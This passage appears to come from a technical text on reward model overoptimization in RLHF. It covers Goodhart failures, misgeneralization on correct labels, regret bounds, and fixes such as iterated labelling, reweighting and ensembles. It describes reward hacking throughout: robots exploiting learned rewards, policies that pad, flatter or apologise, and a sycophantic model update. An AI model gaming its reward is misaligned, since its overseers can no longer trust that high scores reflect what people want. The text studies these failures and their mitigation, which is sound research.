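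This is the best-of-n formula, with length in place of d, α = 1 and β = 0.25. The match shows how an error too small to notice in the training data can dominate later, though it doesn't prove anything about language models. Gao and colleagues interpreted their constants similarly. They linked α to selection on noise and attributed β mostly to extremal Goodhart, so they took the fall in β with larger proxies as a sign of greater robustness. This is an interpretation of the fit, since they didn't separately test what caused the decline.

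*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Regressional Goodhart, which comes from selecting on noise, is the easier problem because anyone who knows how noisy a score is can discount it. Extremal failures are harder to predict because behaviour can change sharply as optimization increases.

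Manheim and Garrabrant also describe causal Goodhart, where someone raises a quantity that is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. For example, informative answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. Gao and colleagues expected this effect to look much like selection on noise when it appeared in their curves.

### Adversarial exploitation

In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its own goals causes the failure. The agent may know which measure the regulator uses and choose its actions accordingly. Gao and colleagues didn't think their models were capable of such strategies and warned that their scaling laws might break down for models that were.

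Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial category covers more than deliberate manipulation. It includes "cobra effects", named after a supposed episode in colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. In one version, the regulator rewards an agent according to the measure, and the agent's search for reward pushes the measure out of its reliable range. Reinforcement learning on a reward model's scores fits this description whether or not the policy represents anything about the reward model. The damage comes through the same extremal failure, and a plot of score against true reward could look the same in both cases.

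### What a gold model cannot reveal

In these experiments the gold model is both the evaluator and the standard of success. In the earlier notation, h and r* are the same function, so evaluator error, h(x) − r*(x), is zero for every output. Any gap between proxy and gold scores must therefore come from the proxy's error in predicting the evaluator. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They give the robot hand as a case their set-up leaves out, in which labellers choose something that only appears to match their intent.

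The riddle is a small example of the problem. The gold model scored the pothole answer at 0.55 and "A sponge" at 0.48, so the experiment counted the pothole answer as an improvement, even though most people would say that only the sponge is right.

Using more than one gold model helps a little. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* uses two from different families and checks them with a judge from a third, which makes a result less likely to depend on the quirks of a single network. This doesn't help with mistakes that all the models share. Lambert describes a check that needs no gold model, which is to split the human comparisons in half, train one reward model on each half, optimize against one model and score the results with the other. This can expose errors peculiar to one reward model, but not consistent mistakes by the labellers, which will be in both halves.

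Suppose the evaluators of the robot hand did prefer hovering, and a large gold model had learned this preference from them. A proxy trained on the gold model's labels would reward hovering, and the policy would learn to hover. The proxy score and the gold reward would rise together, so the plot would show no overoptimization. Detecting the failure would require a measure that didn't depend on the evaluators' judgment, such as the simulator's record of the distance between the hand and the ball.

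## Misgeneralization by the reward model

In the gold-model experiments, the same model supplied the labels and judged the results, so evaluator error could not have caused the fall in gold reward. Casper and colleagues explain that reward models can "misgeneralize to be poor reward proxies, even from correctly-labeled training data."

To make this exact, let D be the distribution of behaviour that the evaluators labelled, and let π be the policy after training on the reward model r̂. Write L_D(r̂) for the reward model's average error on new examples from D, and L_π(r̂) for its average error on the policy's outputs. Reward-model misgeneralization means that

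- the labels are correct, so the evaluators' judgments h match the true reward r* on the labelled behaviour;
- L_D(r̂) is low; and
- L_π(r̂) is high.

If the labels were wrong, the reward model might be predicting the evaluators' mistakes. If L_D(r̂) were high, the reward model would just be a bad model, like the proxies that Gao and colleagues trained on fewer than 2,000 comparisons, which did little better than chance.

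The definition is relative to a policy, so a reward model can be accurate for one policy and badly wrong for another. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 research agenda, gives an example from Atari games. Researchers froze the fully trained reward model from their best run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent's score according to the reward model kept rising while its actual game score plummeted.

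*From Approximation to Emergence* measures the error by comparing the preference loss under the two distributions, and calls the mismatch a "reward-model generalization gap". But preference loss can also rise without the reward model getting any worse. If training makes all the policy's outputs about equally good, evaluators' choices between them become close to random, and even a perfect reward model can't predict them. Comparing the reward model's scores with the true reward avoids this problem, but it only works in experiments where someone knows the true reward.

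### Why correct labels leave the reward open

The case for expecting such failures has four steps:

1. Evaluators label behaviour from particular sources.
2. Many different reward functions fit those labels about equally well.
3. Training moves the policy toward behaviour on which those functions disagree.
4. The reward model's score there is an extrapolation, which the labels neither confirm nor rule out.

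The labelled responses used to train a reward model may not come from the policy that the reward model will train. In a dialogue task in *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), a 52-billion-parameter model had written the labelled answers, while the policy was a small version of Google's PaLM 2.

The second step is usually called underspecification. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) explains that many models can reach a low loss on both training and validation data, yet some of them do badly on other kinds of data because of the kinds of solution their training favours. More data of the same kind may not help. Casper and colleagues note that several reward functions can fit the feedback even with infinitely many examples. One reason is that examples from D, however many there are, provide no information about behaviour that never occurs in D.

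Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by pretraining a language model five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuning each copy five times on the same comparisons, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 models performed almost identically on held-out data. For summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, the difference in seeds led them to pick different ones more than half the time.

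An accuracy of 71% leaves plenty of room for models to disagree on ordinary summaries too, so this result alone doesn't show that the policy's training matters. The better evidence is that disagreement grew during that training. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled summaries every 2,000 steps and found that the reward models' rankings became less correlated, especially when the KL penalty was weak. (Some of this could have another cause: if the summaries also became more alike, they would have been harder to rank.)

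The third step predicts this growth in disagreement. Liu and colleagues point out that an optimized policy may favour outputs that were rare or absent in the preference data. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the resulting error "decision-dependent", because the policy's training determines where the reward model must extrapolate.

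An extrapolated score can still be right, and RLHF would hardly work if reward models couldn't correctly score behaviour that nobody labelled. But errors in the two directions have different effects. Scoring a good output too low makes the policy produce it less often, which is a missed opportunity, while scoring a bad output too high makes the policy produce more of it.

### Three robots trained on correct labels

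The clearest demonstration is *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022), which used simulated tasks with known reward functions. In the main experiments, every comparison was labelled with the true reward, so evaluator error was impossible. In the three tasks, a jointed arm reaches for a target, a robot feeds a person with a spoon, and a robot scratches an itch on a person's arm.

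To get behaviour of varying quality, they made an expert policy act at random 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the time. They compared every pair among 324 recordings, 52,326 pairs in total. After fitting a reward model to these comparisons, they trained a new policy on its scores for a million steps. They also trained a policy on the true reward for comparison.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
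|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

To check whether the reinforcement learning had failed, Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to score both the policy trained on it and the policy trained on the true reward. In all three tasks, the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher despite doing worse on the true reward, so the algorithm had found a policy that scores well on the learned reward. In the feeding task, that policy scored 277 on the learned reward and −27 on the true reward, while the policy trained on the true reward scored 124 and 129.

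The trained feeding robot moved its spoon toward the person's head and even behind it. This mistake is easy to reconstruct. Let y be the spoon's position in centimetres along a line through the mouth, with zero at the mouth, negative values in front of the face and positive values behind it. Ignoring spills and the other terms, the true reward is −|y|, which is highest at the mouth. In front of the face, −|y| equals y, so a reward model that has learned "y" ranks every pair of positions there correctly. Few if any of the recordings showed a spoon behind the head, where the two rewards differ. At 20 cm past the mouth, the true reward is −20, but the learned reward is +20, higher than its value of zero for feeding the person.

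The reaching robot folded its arm and spun very fast. In the recordings, faster joints went with slightly higher reward, so the reward model learned a small positive weight on joint speed. Spinning produced speeds far beyond those in the recordings, so the small weight gave a large score. When the folded arm wasn't spinning, the reward model correctly ranked it below an arm that reached the target.

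More data helped unevenly. As the number of comparisons rose from 780 to 52,326, the success rate rose from 6% to 60% for feeding but only from 0% to 1.3% for scratching. In the reaching task, success rose from 4% to 10%, but the average true reward fell from −13 to −43. Validation accuracy did not reliably predict policy quality. In experiments with noisy labels, some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse policies than others with 98.5%.

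A larger reward model could misgeneralize more than a smaller one. Tien and colleagues compared learned rewards with the true reward using a distance that is zero when two reward functions are equivalent. A larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the labelled behaviour (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the behaviour that appeared during reinforcement learning (0.707 against 0.598). The larger network therefore fit better on D and worse on π, as in the definition.

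A different kind of failure appeared when the researchers let the reward model observe the spoon and the person but not the food. Feeding success fell to 4%, from 97% in a comparable run with full information, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping the food on it. By the same distance measure, this reward model was already far from the true reward on the labelled behaviour (0.684), so it was wrong even before the policy moved away from that behaviour. A reward model for the robot hand that received only the camera image could likewise have lacked information about depth.

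With enough data, the reward model for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, was roughly right. After 52,326 comparisons, it scored the policy trained on the true reward at 816 and the policy trained on the learned reward at 191, so the second policy's poor performance was mostly a failure of reinforcement learning. Tien and colleagues attribute the difference from the tasks where the reward model failed to the simplicity of HalfCheetah's true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed.

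The researchers chose their main tasks because these showed the problem, so we can't tell from the results how common it is. They also kept the labels fixed while the policy trained, whereas Christiano and colleagues kept collecting new ones. But the experiments do show that correct labels and high accuracy on new pairs aren't enough to prevent the problem.

### Low training error, high regret

The same point holds as a piece of mathematics. A policy's regret is the true reward it loses compared with the best available policy. One might hope that a reward model with a low enough training error would guarantee low regret, but no threshold above zero is low enough. For every δ > 0, there are a true reward r*, a reward model r̂ and a distribution of labelled behaviour D such that

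L_D(r̂) < δ, yet the policy that maximises r̂ has a regret of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A reward model can have a tiny average error on labelled answers and still lead to a policy with no true reward. Suppose nearly all the labelled answers are ordinary and have a true reward of 0.9, but a small fraction ε are strange and have a true reward of 0. The reward model scores ordinary answers correctly at 0.9 but gives strange ones a score of 1. Its mean squared error is ε × 1² = ε, which we can make as small as we like. The policy that maximizes the reward model's score always gives a strange answer, so its true reward is 0 when it could have been 0.9.

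If ε is one in 10,000, the mean squared error is 0.0001. A set of 5,000 comparisons contains 10,000 answers, so there is about a 37% chance that it has no strange answer for even a perfectly careful evaluator to mark down.

A KL penalty helps here, up to a point. If the policy starts out producing the same answers as D, the formula for the optimal policy gives:

| Penalty coefficient β | Share of strange answers | Average score | Average true reward |
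|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 69% | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| 0.005 | over 99.99% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the general principle behind the table. Under a KL penalty, evaluating the reward model on the policy's outputs amounts to evaluating it on the starting policy's outputs, weighted by the exponential factor in the formula for the optimal policy. The strange answer can have nearly all the weight in the policy's objective even though it has almost none in the ordinary training error.

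Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a bound that shows when low training error is enough. With L_D as the mean squared error,

|average of (r̂ − r*) under π| ≤ C · √L_D

where C is the square root of the average of (π(x)/D(x))² over the labelled distribution. C equals 1 if the policy's outputs match the labelled ones and grows as the policy concentrates on things that were rare. The proof rewrites the average under π as a weighted average under D, with weights π(x)/D(x), and applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

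For a policy that always gives the strange answer, C is 1/√ε = 100 and √L_D is 0.01. Their product is 1, which is exactly how far the score exceeds the true reward, so the bound can't be tightened in general. If the policy does something that never occurs in D, C is infinite and the bound doesn't limit that gap.

Tang and colleagues also show that C is at most the product of a factor for changes in the prompts and a factor for changes in the policy's responses. Only the response factor measures policy-induced shift. A reward model can also fail because users ask about things that the labelled prompts never covered, even if the policy never trained. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) separates the effects of the two kinds of shift experimentally by shifting the prompts, the responses or both.

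*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) gives a related example, in which many comparisons still leave a gap in coverage. Four actions have true rewards of −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. Evaluators compare the two worst actions n − 1 times, and compare the action worth −1 with the one worth 0 only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the worse action wins that single comparison about 27% of the time. When it does, and n is over 500, there is at least an even chance that the fitted reward is higher for one of the two worst actions than for the best one. Raising n doesn't help, because the extra comparisons all go to the same pair. An unlucky label contributes to the failure, so this isn't a pure case of misgeneralization, but the fitted policy depends on a comparison that was made only once.

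### Is it a measurement problem?

In an RLHF Book lecture, Lambert says overoptimization "isn't a generalization problem", and his textbook explains why. In ordinary overfitting, he writes, a model memorizes its training examples, so it improves on those and gets worse on held-out examples of the same task. In overoptimization, the model gets better at the proxy objective, even on held-out data, but "the metric itself was never quite right".

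The model in this argument is the policy, and Lambert is right that it needn't have memorized anything. A policy that has learned to write long, confident answers will write them for new prompts too, and the reward model will score them highly. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, reports both that RLHF models generalize impressively to new prompts and that imperfect rewards lead to misgeneralization. Both can be true if the policy generalizes well from its training prompts to new ones, while the reward model generalizes badly from the labelled responses to the policy's new responses.

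Testing on held-out data, the standard check for overfitting, would miss the reward model's failure. Scoring the policy's answers to held-out prompts with the same reward model tests only whether the policy has learned to score highly under that model. Holding out labelled comparisons tests the reward model only on D. Neither test compares the reward model's scores with correct judgments of the optimized policy's answers.

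Lambert's chapter also gives good evidence that reward models fail in this way. When researchers at Anthropic ran the split-data check described earlier, the policy's gains on one reward model stopped transferring to the other at about 150,000 training samples. Consistent mistakes by the labellers can't explain this, because both halves of the data would contain them. Eisenstein and colleagues add that the two models shared their pretraining, which probably made them more alike and caused the check to understate the problem.

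Some of the remaining disagreement is about words. The feeding robot's reward, "y", was wrong about the space behind the head from the moment it was fitted, and training the policy didn't change the reward, so it is fair to say that it was never right. But it was nearly right about the labelled positions and wrong about the others, which is what people ordinarily mean by bad generalization.

There is also disagreement about whether a reward model that predicted the evaluators perfectly on every possible output would solve the problem. On a pure generalization view it would, but on a measurement view it wouldn't, because the evaluators' judgments in a controlled setting can differ from what users want. In the earlier notation, the reward model's error r̂ − h would be zero, but h − r* would remain.

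Some of Lambert's examples fit misgeneralization, and others fit the measurement view. He mentions policies that repeat rare tokens because of quirks in the reward model, and his lecture shows an answer that just repeats the word "Javascript". It is hard to believe that any evaluator would prefer that. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 fits the measurement view better. OpenAI had included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and A/B testers preferred the new version, so a reward model that predicted those users' preferences perfectly might still have rewarded flattery.

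The two kinds of case can again be told apart only by asking the original evaluators about the policy's outputs, so the slogan is too strong as a general claim about overoptimization. Lambert lists overfitting of the reward model as a possible source of error and calls it an open question which errors cause the failures. He thinks RLHF can never fully solve the problem because its reward comes from a learned model, and that reasoning is close to the view the slogan rejects.

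### Searched inputs and shifted inputs

A more serious objection to the diagnosis is that policy-induced shift differs from other kinds of distribution shift. Training a policy searches for outputs that score highly, and this tends to collect the reward model's errors, as selecting on any noisy measure does. When a medical classifier moves to a new hospital, the patients there haven't been selected because the classifier gets them wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues call the policy's dynamic "semi-adversarial" and mention distribution shift separately. Liu and colleagues compare the problem to selective inference, the branch of statistics that deals with testing a hypothesis on the data that suggested it.

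The effect can be large, as with the rare glitches in the earlier example. Suppose a reward model scores 99% of a new policy's outputs correctly, at 1 or below, but gives the remaining 1% a score of 2 although they are worthless. Tested on a random sample, it would appear to generalize very well. But best-of-n sampling would pick a worthless output 63% of the time at n = 100, and over 99% of the time at n = 500. The candidates come from the same distribution as the random sample, so a shift in the inputs can't explain why the reward model does worse on the winners.

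Eisenstein and colleagues' best-of-n experiments show signs of misgeneralization. Reward models gave their own top picks higher scores than other reward models did, although all of them were trained on the same data. The gap was largest between models from different pretraining runs. Models from the same pretraining run shared some overestimates, so the search selected for systematic errors as well as random quirks of one model.

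But selection can only exploit errors that the reward model makes. If the reward model were right about everything the policy could produce, the search would find only good outputs, however extensive it was. Similarly, in the bound from Tang and colleagues, if L_D is exactly zero, the gap is zero however large C becomes. But that bound applies only to behaviour that the labels cover. Outside that range, the reward model may be wrong even with no training error.

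*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports that a reward model accidentally learned, during its own training, to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. The policy then settled on apologies, and the training run collapsed. The policy's search for high scores explains why apologies took over, but not why they scored highly, because the reward model had learned that error before the search began.

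So the reply correctly explains where the error comes from, but it is less reassuring about what would fix it. Reward models always make some errors, and a strong enough search can turn a 1% error rate into near-certain failure. To be safe under such a search, a reward model has to be right about the highest-scoring outputs, which is a much stricter requirement than being right on average. Under the definition above, every failure to meet this requirement counts as misgeneralization, because error is measured on the optimized policy's outputs. But in the best-of-n example, most people would say that the reward model had generalized well and that its few mistakes mattered because of the search.

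A learned reward can also stay reliable as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small language model on a judge model's estimates of whether its answers were correct, and compared those estimates with an answer key that the judge hadn't seen. Over all 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, so the policy showed no sign of exploiting overrated answers. However, the optimization may not have been very strong, because in 57% of the groups of eight answers used for training, the answers were all right or all wrong, which gave the policy almost no usable signal. The run may also have been too short, since the proxy in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* took up to 200 steps to fail.

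## Do fresh labels, reweighting and ensembles cure overoptimization?

If a policy overoptimizes because its reward model extrapolates badly, correct labels on the policy's current outputs should stop the overoptimization. If the evaluators are wrong, more labels from them should leave the problem in place or make it worse. Attempts to repair RLHF therefore also test what caused the failure, although most change several things at once.

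### Labels collected only at the start

The paper by Christiano and colleagues includes a controlled version of the Pong failure that DeepMind announced in 2017. It tests their usual method, which collects comparisons throughout training, against a variant that collects them all at the start. A program labeled each comparison by picking the clip that earned more reward in the underlying task, so evaluator error was impossible. Both methods used about 5,500 labels in the Atari runs and 700 in the robotics runs.

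The variant did poorly, and in Pong it sometimes led to the endless volleys described earlier. The researchers blamed changes in how often the policy visits each situation (its "occupancy distribution"). The early labels covered the situations an untrained policy reaches, so the reward model learned only the part of the true reward that mattered there.

This could happen in Pong because a paddle that moves at random misses most balls and rarely wins a point. Its clips therefore contain plenty of evidence that losing a point is bad but very little that winning one is good. Suppose the reward model learns −1 for a lost point and 0 for everything else. An endless volley then earns 0, the highest possible total. Winning a point also earns 0, but it leads to a new serve, and the agent might lose the next point.

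This is good evidence for the extrapolation diagnosis, because the labels were correct in both conditions and only their timing differed. But later labels both cover the policy's new behaviour and keep changing the reward model, so the policy has less time to exploit any one mistake.

In the earlier experiment from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a new Atari agent trained on a frozen reward model that had received up to 6,800 labels during another agent's training. The new agent did not do significantly better than the first in any of the nine games, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Labels collected throughout one agent's training were not enough for a second agent, which could reach different situations.

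Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when feedback was frozen. When labelling continued, the true score still sometimes fell while the reward model's score rose, especially with noisy labels. These drops were temporary because an exploit that becomes common soon appears in the clips that evaluators judge.

### Reweighting the old labels

New human labels are expensive. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) tried to get some of the benefit of new labels by making better use of the old ones.

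Their argument starts from what a reward model's training converges to. Let L₀(r̂) be the average preference loss on pairs of responses from the starting policy π₀, and L_π(r̂) the average loss on pairs from the current policy π. Ordinary training minimises L₀. With unlimited labels, it would find the reward model r₀ that is best for π₀. But the policy now needs the reward model r_π that is best for its own outputs, and by definition

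L_π(r₀) ≥ L_π(r_π).

The two losses are generally equal only before the policy changes. After that, more labels on π₀'s responses bring the estimate closer to r₀, which is the wrong target. Statisticians call such an estimate inconsistent because it doesn't converge to the right answer even with unlimited data.

The argument assumes that no reward model of the chosen size and type can match the evaluators exactly. If one could, it would be the best choice for both policies. A limited model has to be more accurate on some kinds of responses than on others, and ordinary training favours the kinds that π₀ produces most often.

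The correction is a standard statistical method called importance weighting. Each labelled pair counts in proportion to how much more likely the current policy is to produce it:

weight = [π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] × [π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)]

Suppose, for example, that π₀ writes short answers three-quarters of the time and long ones the rest of the time, and that training reverses these proportions. A short answer is now a third as likely as before, and a long one three times as likely. Evaluators prefer the longer of two short answers and the shorter of two long ones. When one answer is short and the other long, they split evenly. The reward model is so simple that it can learn only "longer is better" or "shorter is better".

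| Pair | Labelled pairs | Weight | Weighted count | How often the longer answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both short | 900 | 1/9 | 100 | Always |
| One of each | 600 | 1 | 600 | Half the time |
| Both long | 100 | 9 | 900 | Never |

Without weights, the longer answer wins 1,200 of the 1,600 comparisons, so the reward model learns to prefer longer answers. With weights, it wins only 400, so the reward model learns to prefer shorter ones, which is the better rule for the current policy. This takes no new labels, but it makes the result less precise because the 100 long pairs now carry more than half the total weight. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the 1,600 weighted pairs are equivalent to only about 290 unweighted ones.

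#### The retraining loop

Ideally, the reward model would be refitted after every update to the policy, but this would take far too much computation. Ackermann and colleagues instead alternate between long stages:

1. Fit a reward model to labelled pairs from π₀.
2. Train the policy on its scores for 100,000 samples.
3. Calculate a weight for every labelled pair and refit the reward model with those weights.
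4. Continue training the policy on the new scores, with the KL penalty now measured from the latest policy instead of π₀.

The penalty changes because it is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate, and after reweighting that should be near the latest policy.

They first tested the idea on a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a reward model with only four hidden units. Standard training stalled as the reward model became less accurate on the policy's actions. With reweighting, the policy was close to optimal after three stages.

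The language model experiments used a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters to label about 278,000 pairs. The next table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's response to a reference response.

| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | Standard training | Three stages with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
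| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains are large for summaries and about three points for the chatbot. Only the first row averages several runs. The result doesn't depend on one gold model, since the win rate for summaries also rose, from 57.0% to 70.4%, when GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results. Total training time rose modestly, from 549 to 653 minutes.

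#### How much of the gain comes from the weights?

The evidence that distribution shift caused the original shortfall is weaker than it looks from the table. In a separate single run on summaries, Ackermann and colleagues kept the original reward model and changed only the reference point of the KL penalty. This raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 68.6% after two stages and 71.7% after three. Most of the improvement was therefore possible without changing the reward model. Weakening the original penalty also helped, though not as much as the full method.

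The weights in the language experiments were also very mild. Raw weights vary enormously because a response's probability is a product over all its tokens (words or pieces of words). If both responses in a pair have 106 tokens, and each token is twice as likely under the new policy, the raw weight is 2²¹², or about 7 × 10⁶³. To keep such pairs from dominating, the researchers raised every weight to the power 0.001, which turns this one into 1.16. Capping raw weights at 10 as well lowers it to about 1.002. A pair whose tokens are all half as likely still gets about 0.86. The refitted reward models therefore trained on nearly the same data as the first one, weighted in nearly the same way.

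Refitting may still have helped because a small change of emphasis is enough, or because each refitted network makes slightly different mistakes, so the policy can't keep exploiting the same ones. A run that refitted the reward model with all weights equal to 1 would help separate these explanations, but the ablations don't include one. The toy problem, which used the raw weights, is better evidence that the mechanism works as described.

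A more basic limit is that reweighting can make a rare labelled pair count for more but can't add a missing one. In the earlier example, there was a 37% chance that the labelled data contained none of the strange answers, in which case no weights would help. The method also needs the probability that π₀ assigned to each labelled response, which isn't available if the responses came from an unknown source. The gains also shrink with more stages. In one longer run, the win rate was 74.4% after four stages and 74.9% after five.

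### New labels in every round

The more direct fix is to label the new policy's outputs, refit the reward model, train the policy again, and repeat. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested whether this removes overoptimization or only postpones it. In each of four rounds, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. The proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

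In the best configuration, each reward model trained on the labels from all rounds so far, and each policy started again from the original model. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence.

More data could explain part of this, since the fourth reward model had labels for four times as many responses as the first. Wolf and colleagues also tested two versions that kept the amount of data constant, one using only the newest labels and the other using a sample from all rounds. Both did somewhat worse than using all the labels, but still prevented the collapse. This is the paper's most useful comparison for the extrapolation diagnosis, because it changed which policies' responses were labeled without changing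 the number of labels.

After four rounds, every configuration still showed a small amount of overoptimization, and for most methods the gains diminished after the third. One reason is that each round's labels are for outputs of the previous policy, and training then produces a new one. This lag matters less each round if the reward model's remaining errors are small, but it never disappears. Average scores also hid some of the disagreement between proxy and gold scores, whose full distributions diverged again at high KL in every round.

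#### A repaired reward and an unrepaired policy

Continuing each round from the latest policy went badly in the experiments, although it would be more efficient than restarting from the original model, which discards the previous round's training. The continued policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. With the same labelling scheme but a fresh start each time, the policy improved in every round.

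The likely reason is that the continued policy's outputs had lost variety. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs the policy produces, so a policy that has settled on a few bad responses rarely tries a better one, however accurate the new scores are. A compromise, which started each round partway between the previous starting point and the trained policy, improved steadily on average but couldn't fix the worst runs.

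This makes it harder to draw conclusions from a failed repair. The new labels helped when the policy was able to respond to them, but someone who saw only the continued policies might conclude that new labels don't help and that the reward model was never the problem.

### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of reward models whose scores are combined, like the three that Christiano and colleagues averaged. The idea is that if the models make different mistakes, an output that gets an undeserved high score from one will probably not get one from the others.

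*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested three ways of combining the scores of five models:

- Mean: the average score.
- Worst case: the lowest of the five scores.
- Uncertainty-weighted: the average minus λ times the variance of the five scores.

The example below uses λ = 0.5, the value that worked best in the paper's best-of-n tests.

| Output | True quality | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
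|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair, and all models agree | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bad, but one model overrates it | 0 | 3, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.12 |
| Good, but one model underrates it | 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, −1 | 1.4 | −1 | 0.68 |
| Bad, but every model overrates it | 0 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The mean ranks the second output above the first, so one faulty model can mislead the policy. Taking the worst case fixes this but ranks the good output in the third row last. None of the rules catches the mistake in the fourth output, because all the models give it similarly high scores.

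The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and some runs flipped 25% of its labels at random to imitate disagreement among human evaluators. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, using the mean still led to overoptimization, but using either of the two cautious rules did not.

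Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, stopped it without noticeably lowering performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered performance significantly.

These results provide limited evidence about extrapolation. In the best-of-n tests, the candidates came from the same model that had written the labelled responses, so the ensemble protected against errors that the search picked out, rather than against a shift in distribution. Its success isn't by itself evidence that such a shift caused the failure.

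#### Errors that the members share

The obvious next step would be to add more models, but this helps only with errors that differ between them. Suppose the errors of each model have a variance of 1, half from a mistake that all the models share and half from independent quirks. The average of k models then has an error variance of

0.5 + 0.5/k

This is 0.6 for five models and 0.505 for a hundred. It never falls below 0.5.

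The five models in the 2023 experiments were likely to share mistakes because they started from the same pretrained network and trained on the same comparisons. They differed only in the random initialisation of the final scoring layer and the order of the data. Eisenstein and colleagues found that their 25 reward models disagreed most when they came from different pretraining runs. They concluded in the title of their 2023 paper that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

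Wolf and colleagues later tried a different kind of ensemble, made from the reward models of successive rounds. Each member had trained on the outputs of a different policy, so their errors should have overlapped less. With the smaller proxies, averaging their scores gave no significant gain over using only the latest model. Averaging their weights instead did about as well and needed only one network at training time. With the larger proxies, both the mean and the worst-case rule improved results substantially and came close to the best configuration by the fourth round. The comparison covers only two proxy sizes, both tiny by current standards, so it is hard to know whether the trend holds for larger ones.

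### Using the policy's internal states

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (January 2026) introduced R2M, a method that updates the reward model along with the policy but needs no new labels. For each response, the reward model receives the policy's last-layer hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that layer produces as it processes text, and combines them with its own representation of the text. After each policy update, a short training step adjusts only the part that combines the two and the final scoring layer.

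R2M gets the preferences for that training step from the reward model itself. The policy writes a group of responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring response is treated as preferred to the lowest-scoring one. An extra term in the loss widens the score differences within each group.

This seems unlikely to correct mistakes. If the reward model wrongly gives an apology the highest score in a group, the apology becomes the "preferred" response, and the update raises its score further. The paper's comparisons show that this worry is justified when the ranking is used alone. All the rows below use the same reinforcement learning algorithm.

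| Reward model | Dialogue win rate (Llama 3 8B) | Summary win rate (Pythia 2.8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 30.2% | 75.3% |
| Scoring layer updated on its own rankings | 31.8% | 66.9% |
| Hidden states added but no updates | 27.4% | 50.6% |
| R2M, with both | 38.2% | 81.6% |

Training the reward model on its own rankings barely helped in dialogue and made summarization worse. Adding hidden states without training the reward model to use them was worse than keeping the frozen model unchanged. Combining the two beat the frozen model on both tasks. In dialogue, the average answer got shorter, so the gain wasn't due to length.

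R2M also made the reward model more accurate. In the Llama experiment, the original reward model was 72.3% accurate on held-out comparisons from a standard preference dataset. Accuracy fell to 69.2% when the untrained new part was added, then rose to 78.6% by the end of training. The hidden states therefore seem to contain information about quality that the original reward model lacked.

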